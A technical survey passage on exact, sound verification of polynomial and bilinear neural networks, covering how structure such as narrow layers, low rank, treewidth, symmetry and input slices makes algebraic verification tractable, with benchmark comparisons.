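Fatnassi and Shoukry report that PolyARBerNN solved problems with ten constraints, 200 variables and degree 30 in about 20 seconds, while z3 and Yices had not finished after an hour. A polynomial of degree 30 in 200 variables can have more than $10^{37}$ monomials, so the test polynomials must have contained only a tiny fraction of them. The polynomial of a trained network normally contains nearly all the monomials that its degree allows, so these times don't show that 200 inputs are feasible for a polynomial network.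 If the network's polynomial has $n$ inputs and degree 4 in each, a box has $5^n$ Bernstein coefficients, which is 390,625 for eight inputs and about 9.8 million for ten. That is manageable for one box, but a proof may need many boxes if the margin is small.

Fatnassi and Shoukry also used PolyARBerNN to control an oscillator. At each time step, the solver had to find a control input that satisfied nine constraints in four variables with degrees up to 153 in one case, and twelve constraints in five variables with degrees up to 82 in the other. It kept the system under control in both cases, while z3 and Yices exceeded the 60-second limit. However, the task was again to find one solution rather than prove that none exists, and the only neural network involved was the one that guides the solver.

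### Polynomial networks with thousands of inputs

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, by Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, verifies networks that are themselves polynomial. These networks classify images by multiplying weighted sums of the pixels, and the largest have 27,648 inputs. The verification method repeatedly divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes and bounds the difference $g$ between two class scores on each, without using real algebraic geometry.

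If pixel $x_i$ can range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lower bound comes from the function

$$g(x)+\alpha\sum_i(x_i-l_i)(x_i-u_i).$$

The added sum is never positive inside the box, so the new function never exceeds $g$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the new function is also convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. When this minimum is positive, class $c$ scores higher than the rival class everywhere in the box.

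The method can handle so many inputs because each pixel changes only slightly. If $n$ pixels can each change by at most $\varepsilon$, the new function lies at most $\alpha n\varepsilon^2$ below $g$. For 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=1/255$, this maximum gap is about $0.012\alpha$. If every pixel could range from 0 to 1, the maximum gap would be $196\alpha$. Halving all the ranges once to improve the bound would then create $2^{784}$ boxes.

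Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the method complete because the bounds converge to the true minimum as the boxes shrink. But if the minimum of $g$ is exactly zero, the lower bound may approach zero without ever becoming positive, and the method may keep dividing boxes forever. A CAD would detect the tie, but computing one is impractical with 784 inputs.

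## Structure that can replace low input dimension

Exact methods can handle a dense polynomial of degree 4 with up to about eight inputs. Some networks with hundreds of inputs still reduce to small problems, because their weights or connections restrict how the output can depend on the inputs.

### A narrow first layer

Suppose a network has $n$ inputs but only $h$ units in its first layer. These units compute weighted sums $z=Wx+b$, where $W$ is an $h\times n$ matrix, and the output depends on $x$ only through $z$. So $f(x)=p(z)$ for some polynomial $p$ in $h$ variables. If $Z$ is the set of all values of $Wx+b$ for $x$ in the region $R$, then

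$$\forall x\in R:\ f(x)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\forall z\in Z:\ p(z)>0.$$

This reduction is exact because every $z$ in $Z$ comes from an allowed input. It also works for wide layers whose weight matrix has low rank. For example, a layer of 100 units with a weight matrix of rank 3 still gives only three variables. The reduction is also why a narrow first layer lowers the ED degree.

For example, suppose 100 sensors feed the running network. Each reading $s_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and

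$$x_1=-\tfrac25+\tfrac1{400}(s_1+\dots+s_{100}),$$

while $x_2$ is any other weighted sum of the readings. Then $x_1$ always lies between $-0.65$ and $-0.15$. The test property covers all these values whatever $x_2$ is, so class $c$ wins for every possible set of readings.

The shape of $Z$ depends on the region. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\xi$ becomes a solid ellipsoid if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent. The shortest change in the input that changes $z$ by $v$ is $W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}v$, and its squared length is $v^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}v$. With $z_0=W\xi+b$, the ellipsoid is therefore

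$$(z-z_0)^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}(z-z_0)<\varepsilon^2.$$

This is a single quadratic inequality in $h$ variables, however large $n$ is.

A box becomes a *zonotope*. Each point in it is the image of the box's centre plus a multiple of each column of $W$, where the range of the corresponding input limits each multiple. For two units, the zonotope is a polygon with at most $2n$ sides. For $h$ units, it has at most $2\binom{n}{h-1}$ flat sides. With 784 pixels, it can have up to 1,568 sides for two units, 613,872 for three and 160 million for four.

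With 20 inputs and two first-layer units, the original box has about 61 million faces with at most two free coordinates, while the zonotope is a polygon with at most 40 corners, 40 edges and one interior. If a zonotope has too many sides, we can enclose it in a simpler region. A proof on the larger region covers the zonotope too, but a counterexample there may not correspond to any allowed input.

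The reduction is much less useful if the inputs can't vary continuously. When every input must be $1$ or $-1$, $Z$ can consist of $2^n$ separate points. For a single squaring unit, the output $(a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n)^2$ is positive for all allowed inputs exactly when the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete partition problem. *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization* (Soltanalian and Mousavi, 2026) uses this problem to show that low rank alone does not make quadratic optimisation easy.

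### One quadratic over a ball

A network with one squaring or bilinear layer is easy to verify on a ball, even if the layer is wide. The critical equations reduce to one equation in one unknown, which can have up to $2n$ solutions. For a ball, a direct method finds the minimum without comparing them all.

Let $B$ be the difference between two scores, and write $x=\xi+y$. Then

$$B=B(\xi)+g^\top y+y^\top Ay,$$

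where $g$ is the gradient at $\xi$. Inside the ball, $\|y\|^2-\varepsilon^2$ is never positive, so for any $\mu\ge0$,

$$B\ \ge\ B+\mu\left(\|y\|^2-\varepsilon^2\right).$$

If $\mu$ is large enough to make every eigenvalue of $A+\mu I$ nonnegative, the right-hand side is convex, and its minimum is easy to find and gives a lower bound on $B$. For a ball, the best $\mu$ makes this bound equal to the true minimum. We can find this $\mu$ by calculating the eigenvalues of $A$ and then solving an equation in one unknown.

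At the centre of the running network's hyperbola, $g=0$ and $B(\xi)=1$. The lowest eigenvalue of $A$ is about $-8.09$, so the minimum of $B$ on the ball is about $1-8.09\,\varepsilon^2$. It reaches zero at the radius we found earlier, $0.3516$. For $\varepsilon=0.35$, we can choose $\mu=8.1$ and write

$$B=8.1\left(0.35^2-y_1^2-y_2^2\right)+0.1(y_1-10y_2)^2+1.1y_2^2+0.00775.$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative inside the ball and the last is positive, so the network predicts class $c$ throughout the ball. We can check this identity by expanding it, as with the one for the test strip.

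*The Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (2019) extends the method beyond balls, minimising one quadratic subject to any single quadratic constraint, including a nonconvex one. The slowest step is solving a generalised eigenvalue problem, and the running time is linear in the size of the input.

### The same quadratic over a box

A box has a separate constraint for each input, and each constraint needs its own multiplier. The convex bounds of Abad Rocamora and colleagues use these multipliers but set them all to the same value $\alpha$. With several constraints, even the best multipliers may not give the true minimum or maximum. For example, the network from the section on hardness has one squaring unit for each edge of a graph. If the graph is a triangle and every input lies between 0 and 1, the largest output is 2, but the best upper bound from multipliers is $\tfrac94$.

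Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019), in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints*, note that even a single eigenvalue of the wrong sign makes quadratic optimization over a box NP-hard, but they prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the rank of the quadratic is fixed. Their algorithm factors the matrix of the quadratic as $U^\top V$, where $U$ and $V$ each have $r$ rows. The output of a bilinear layer with $r$ units already has this form.

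The $2r$ weighted sums in $Ux$ and $Vx$ map the box to a zonotope in $2r$ dimensions with $O(n^{2r-1})$ faces. On each face, the algorithm uses a linear program to look for a stationary point. One point per face is enough, because the quadratic takes the same value at all stationary points of a face. If the output also has linear terms, as it does when the units have biases, the number of linear programs grows as $n^{2r+1}$. For two bilinear units, ignoring constant factors, this is about 3.2 million programs with 20 inputs and about $3\times10^{14}$ with 784 pixels. The algorithm must also store every face in memory.

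Upper bounds on a sum of squares are easier to check. If the output is a sum of $r$ squares with positive weights, it is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of an $r$-dimensional zonotope. In this case, Soltanalian and Mousavi bound the number of corners by

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{j}.$$

For 784 pixels, there are at most 1,568 corners for two units and 613,874 for three. With two units, an algorithm can visit the corners in order of angle in time proportional to $n\log n$.

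### Analysing a bilinear layer from its weights

The eigenvalue calculation for a ball resembles one that interpretability researchers already use. Pearce and colleagues decompose bilinear layers from their weights alone. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes an earlier version that represents a layer by sets of eigenvectors. For verification, we apply the same decomposition to the difference between two class scores. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are the directions in which the winning class's lead curves downwards.

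The matrix $A$ depends on the pair of classes but not on the image, so ten classes need 45 decompositions of $784\times784$ matrices, one for each pair of digits. Each new image then requires only a change of coordinates and one equation in one unknown for each of the nine other classes.

Pearce and colleagues also found low-rank structure in bilinear layers trained on various tasks. To use this structure in a proof, we can keep the largest eigenvalues of $A$ and bound the effect of the rest. Let $E$ be the part we drop and $\|E\|$ its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For a change $y$ in the input, dropping $E$ alters the score difference by at most $\|E\|\,\|y\|^2$, which we subtract from the margin found for the simpler quadratic. As with the convex bounds of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, this correction is small if each pixel changes slightly, but it may exceed the margin if every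 pixel can range from 0 to 1.

*Weight-based Decomposition* reports that fine-tuning can replace a language model's SiLU activations with bilinear ones, and that the model then reaches the loss expected of one pretrained with bilinear layers. Such fine-tuning could extend the method to layers of existing models. A certificate for such a layer would cover every activation vector in a given ball, but it wouldn't prove anything about the model's response to a set of texts, because that response also depends on the attention layers and all the other bilinear layers.

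### Stacking layers

With a second bilinear layer, the output has degree 4 and eigenvectors no longer solve the problem. Rotating the coordinates can diagonalise one symmetric matrix, but the quadratics entering the second layer generally have different eigenvectors. As we saw, verification is already ∀R-complete for networks with two squaring layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* represents a deep bilinear model without attention as a tree-like graph with sparse interactions. If this representation leaves out small interactions, a proof about the graph applies to the model only with a bound on their combined effect.

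Verification time remains polynomial in the number of inputs if the second layer has a fixed number of units. The first layer can have any width. If the second layer has $k$ squaring units, the weighted sums entering them are quadratics $Q_1(x),\dots,Q_k(x)$, and the output is $p(Q_1,\dots,Q_k)$ for some polynomial $p$. When $k=1$, we can use eigenvalues to find the exact range of $Q_1$ on a ball, then use a Sturm sequence to study $p$ on that interval.

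For larger $k$, the relevant results concern systems of a few quadratics in many variables. In 1993 Alexander Barvinok gave an algorithm that decides whether $k$ quadratic inequalities in $n$ variables have a common solution. Basu gives its running time as $n^{O(k)}$. Grigoriev and Pasechnik, in *Polynomial-time computing over quadratic maps I*, quote $n^{O(k^2)}$ for homogeneous equations. Both bounds are polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is fixed.

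Grigoriev and Pasechnik go further and find a point on every connected piece of the set where $p(Q_1,\dots,Q_k)=0$. If $p$ has degree $d$, their algorithm takes

$$(dn)^{O(k)}$$

operations. It uses the critical points of the coordinate $x_1$, which satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^k\frac{\partial p}{\partial Y_j}(Y)\,\nabla Q_j(x)=(\lambda,0,\dots,0),\qquad Y_j=Q_j(x).$$

The gradient of a quadratic is linear in $x$, so if we treat the $k$ values $Y_j$ as separate unknowns, the equations for $x$ are linear. After a small deformation, these equations determine all but at most $k$ coordinates of $x$ in terms of the other unknowns, leaving a problem in at most $2k$ variables instead of $n$. The same approach can find the exact minimum of such an output, or the limiting value if there is no minimum.

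Basu describes a version that also allows inequalities. To restrict the inputs to a ball, we add the squared distance from $\xi$ as one more quadratic, so $k$ increases by only one. A box requires one quadratic per input, so the exponent grows with $n$.

The infinitesimals and the unspecified constant in the exponent cause the same practical problems as in the general critical-point algorithm, so it is unclear how many inputs an implementation could handle, even for $k=2$.

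### Few variables of high degree

The 2026 critical-point algorithm also benefits if most variables have low degree. Berthomieu and colleagues tested it on random polynomials of degree 12 in $n$ variables, in which $n-k$ partial derivatives have degree 1. A variable with such a derivative appears only in terms of total degree at most 2, so each test polynomial is the sum of a degree-12 polynomial in $k$ variables and a quadratic in all $n$.

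The table gives the times in seconds. A dash means that the program had not finished after 25 days.

| Variables $n$ | High-degree variables $k$ | CAD | New algorithm | HypersurfaceRegions | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 260 | 24 | 220 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 64,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | — | — | 480,000 | — |
| 12 | 2 | 20,000 | 31 | 850 | — |
| 12 | 3 | — | 20,000 | 19,000 | — |
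| 20 | 2 | — | 110 | 3,300 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | — | 56,000 | error | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | — | 210 | 5,900 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | — | 960 | 200,000 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1,200 | 15,000 | 19 |
| 150 | 0 | error | 7,300 | 100,000 | 10 |

The new algorithm took 16 minutes to solve a problem in $n=50$ variables when $k=2$ of them had high degree, but it could not solve a problem in eight variables when $k=4$. This is because of the number of complex solutions, which Berthomieu and colleagues report as 29,282 for the unsolved problem and at most 2,662 for all the others. These numbers equal $2\cdot11^4$ and $2\cdot11^3$, so they depend on $k$ but not on $n$. Increasing $n$ from 8 to 50 with $k=2$ made the problem take 40 times as long, whereas increasing $k$ from 2 to 3 with $n=8$ made it take about 460 times as long.

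CAD did best on the purely quadratic polynomials, where it needed one second for 100 variables. The SMT solver was usually fast, as in the earlier tests, but it failed on both problems with 12 variables.

A network has this structure if it adds the output of a small deep network on $k$ inputs to that of a single squaring layer on all $n$ inputs. An ordinary fully connected network with two squaring layers lacks it, because every input normally appears in terms of degree 4.

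A related structure allows products of high-degree and quadratic variables. Suppose a few inputs $x$ set the operating mode of a controller, and the output is quadratic in the remaining inputs $y$:

$$f(x,y)=y^\top A(x)\,y+b(x)^\top y+c(x).$$

For a fixed $x$, this is nonnegative for every $y$ exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}A(x)&\tfrac12b(x)\\[2pt]\tfrac12b(x)^\top&c(x)\end{pmatrix}$$

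has no negative eigenvalue. The signs of the coefficients of its characteristic polynomial determine this, and these coefficients are polynomials in $x$ alone. We have therefore eliminated all the variables in $y$ at once. If the entries have degree at most 10 and there are 48 variables in $y$, the coefficients have degree at most 490. With two mode inputs, the problem that remains has high degree but only two variables.

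### Low treewidth

Some problems have many variables, but each polynomial involves only a few of them. *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure with a graph that has one vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same polynomial.

A *tree decomposition* arranges sets of variables, called bags, in a tree. Any two variables joined by an edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The *width* is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of the graph is the smallest width of any tree decomposition. A chain in which each variable occurs only with its neighbours has treewidth 1. If every pair of $n$ variables occurs together, the treewidth is $n-1$.

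In a CAD, eliminating a variable produces polynomials that contain only its neighbours in the graph. This allows Wu and colleagues to carry out the projection phase as a dynamic programme:

1. Assign each polynomial to a bag that contains all its variables.
2. Start at the leaves of the tree and pass the polynomials towards the root.
3. When a variable appears in no bag further up, eliminate it and pass on the resulting polynomials.

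Each elimination can still roughly square the degrees and the number of polynomials. But eliminations in separate branches don't compound, so the exponent depends on the height of the tree instead of the total number of variables. If the treewidth $k$ is constant, there is a balanced decomposition whose height is proportional to $\log n$, with at most $24(k+1)$ variables in each bag. Repeated squaring along a branch then produces an exponent of the form $2^{O(\log n)}$, which is a power of $n$. For $m$ polynomials of degree $d$, the bound on the number of cells is essentially

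$$(2md)^{n^{O(1)}}.$$

This is singly exponential in a power of $n$, compared with the doubly exponential bound for ordinary CAD.

The balanced decomposition is mainly useful for the proof. With treewidth 2, its bags could contain 72 variables, more than any problem in the nonlinear experiments had. Wu and colleagues instead used an ordinary decomposition to choose the elimination order. They tested this order on six random nonlinear problems with six to nine variables and treewidth 2 or 3, and it produced the fewest cells, or tied for the fewest, on five. On the problem with nine variables, it produced 52,992 cells, while the best competing order produced 954,432. On the sixth problem, which had eight variables, a competing order produced fewer than half as many cells as theirs.

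Wu and colleagues do not consider neural networks, so the following bound is an inference from their definitions. Take a fully connected network with at most $w$ inputs, outputs and units per layer, and give each hidden unit its own variable. Every equation then contains variables from only two neighbouring layers. We can form one bag from the inputs and the first layer, the next from the first and second layers, and so on. Each bag has at most $2w$ variables, so the treewidth is at most $2w-1$. If two neighbouring layers both have $w$ units and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, all $2w$ variables are adjacent to one another, so no decomposition has smaller width.

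A network with two inputs and ten layers of two units therefore has treewidth at most 3, although its equations contain 22 variables. But this doesn't extend exact verification to networks with many inputs, because the number of inputs must also be at most $w$. We could instead expand the two-input network directly into a polynomial in two variables.

The bound is more relevant to a recurrent network that reads a long sequence. If the network has $w$ hidden units and takes $m$ new inputs at each step, a bag needs only the old hidden values, the new inputs and the new hidden values. The treewidth is at most $2w+m-1$, however long the sequence is. With two hidden units and one new input per step, the treewidth is at most 4 even after 100 inputs. The problem would still have 300 variables, however, whereas the largest nonlinear problems in the experiments had nine.

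For treewidth, a box is a better region than a ball because it limits each input separately and adds no edges to the graph. The equation of a ball contains every input, so it connects them all. We can avoid connecting them all directly by adding up the squared distance one input at a time, with a new variable for each partial sum.

Images are less favourable. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, but these connections form a grid, and a $28\times28$ grid already has treewidth 28.

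### Symmetry

If a polynomial stays the same under every permutation of its variables, we may need to check only inputs with repeated values. *Symbolic Computation with Symmetric Polynomials in Real Algebraic Geometry* (Riener and Vu, 2025) surveys algorithms based on this idea. According to the half-degree principle, a symmetric polynomial of degree 4 is nonnegative everywhere exactly when it is nonnegative at all points with at most two distinct coordinate values. For 100 inputs, we can set $j$ of them to $a$ and the rest to $b$, for each $j$ from 1 to 50. This replaces one problem in 100 variables with 50 problems in two variables.

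A network that combines readings from interchangeable sensors could have this symmetry. The region must be symmetric too, and a ball around an input with unequal coordinates usually isn't, so checking robustness around that input doesn't reduce in the same way. The algorithm must also preserve the symmetry. Riener and Vu point out that the critical-point method breaks it when used with the standard function, $x_1$.

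### Certifying a slice of the input space

If a network has none of these structures, we can let the input vary in only a few directions. For an image $\xi$, consider

$$x=\xi+s\,\xi+t\,(1,\dots,1),$$

where $s$ changes the contrast and $t$ the brightness. After this substitution, the score difference in a network with two squaring layers is a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables. It has at most 15 coefficients, whatever the number of pixels, and we can calculate them by carrying polynomials in $s$ and $t$ through the network layer by layer. CAD or a critical-point method can then decide the property exactly for all settings of brightness and contrast in a given range.

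In some applications, the slice is the whole region of interest. A lender may want to know whether changing two of an applicant's features, with the others fixed, could reverse a decision. A proof in two variables answers that question completely for that applicant, but each new applicant needs another proof.

For general robustness, a slice can be very misleading. Suppose that around an input with 784 pixels the score difference is

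$$B=1-100\,(v\cdot y)^2$$

for some unit vector $v$. The robustness radius is $0.1$, because moving that far along $v$ produces a tie. Now choose a five-dimensional slice at random. The part of $v$ that lies in the slice has a typical length of $\sqrt{5/784}\approx0.08$, so the nearest tie in the slice is about $1.25$ away. An exact calculation on the slice would correctly certify a radius of 1 there, ten times the true radius.

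Choosing the slice from the weights works better. For a ball around $\xi$, we already know that the slice through $\xi$ spanned by the first layer's weight vectors gives the same answer as the full ball. For a box, even this slice can miss violations. Suppose the only first-layer unit computes $x_1+0.1x_2$ and both inputs range from $-1$ to $1$. The weighted sum can reach $1.1$ in the box, but the line through the origin along the unit's weight vector leaves the box at $(1,0.1)$, where the sum is only $1.01$.

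A counterexample on a slice is also a counterexample to the full property. A proof on a slice, combined with a Lipschitz bound, extends only a short distance beyond the slice, and there may still be violations further away. Checking more slices through the same input does not rule these out, because any finite number of lower-dimensional slices has zero volume in the full input space.
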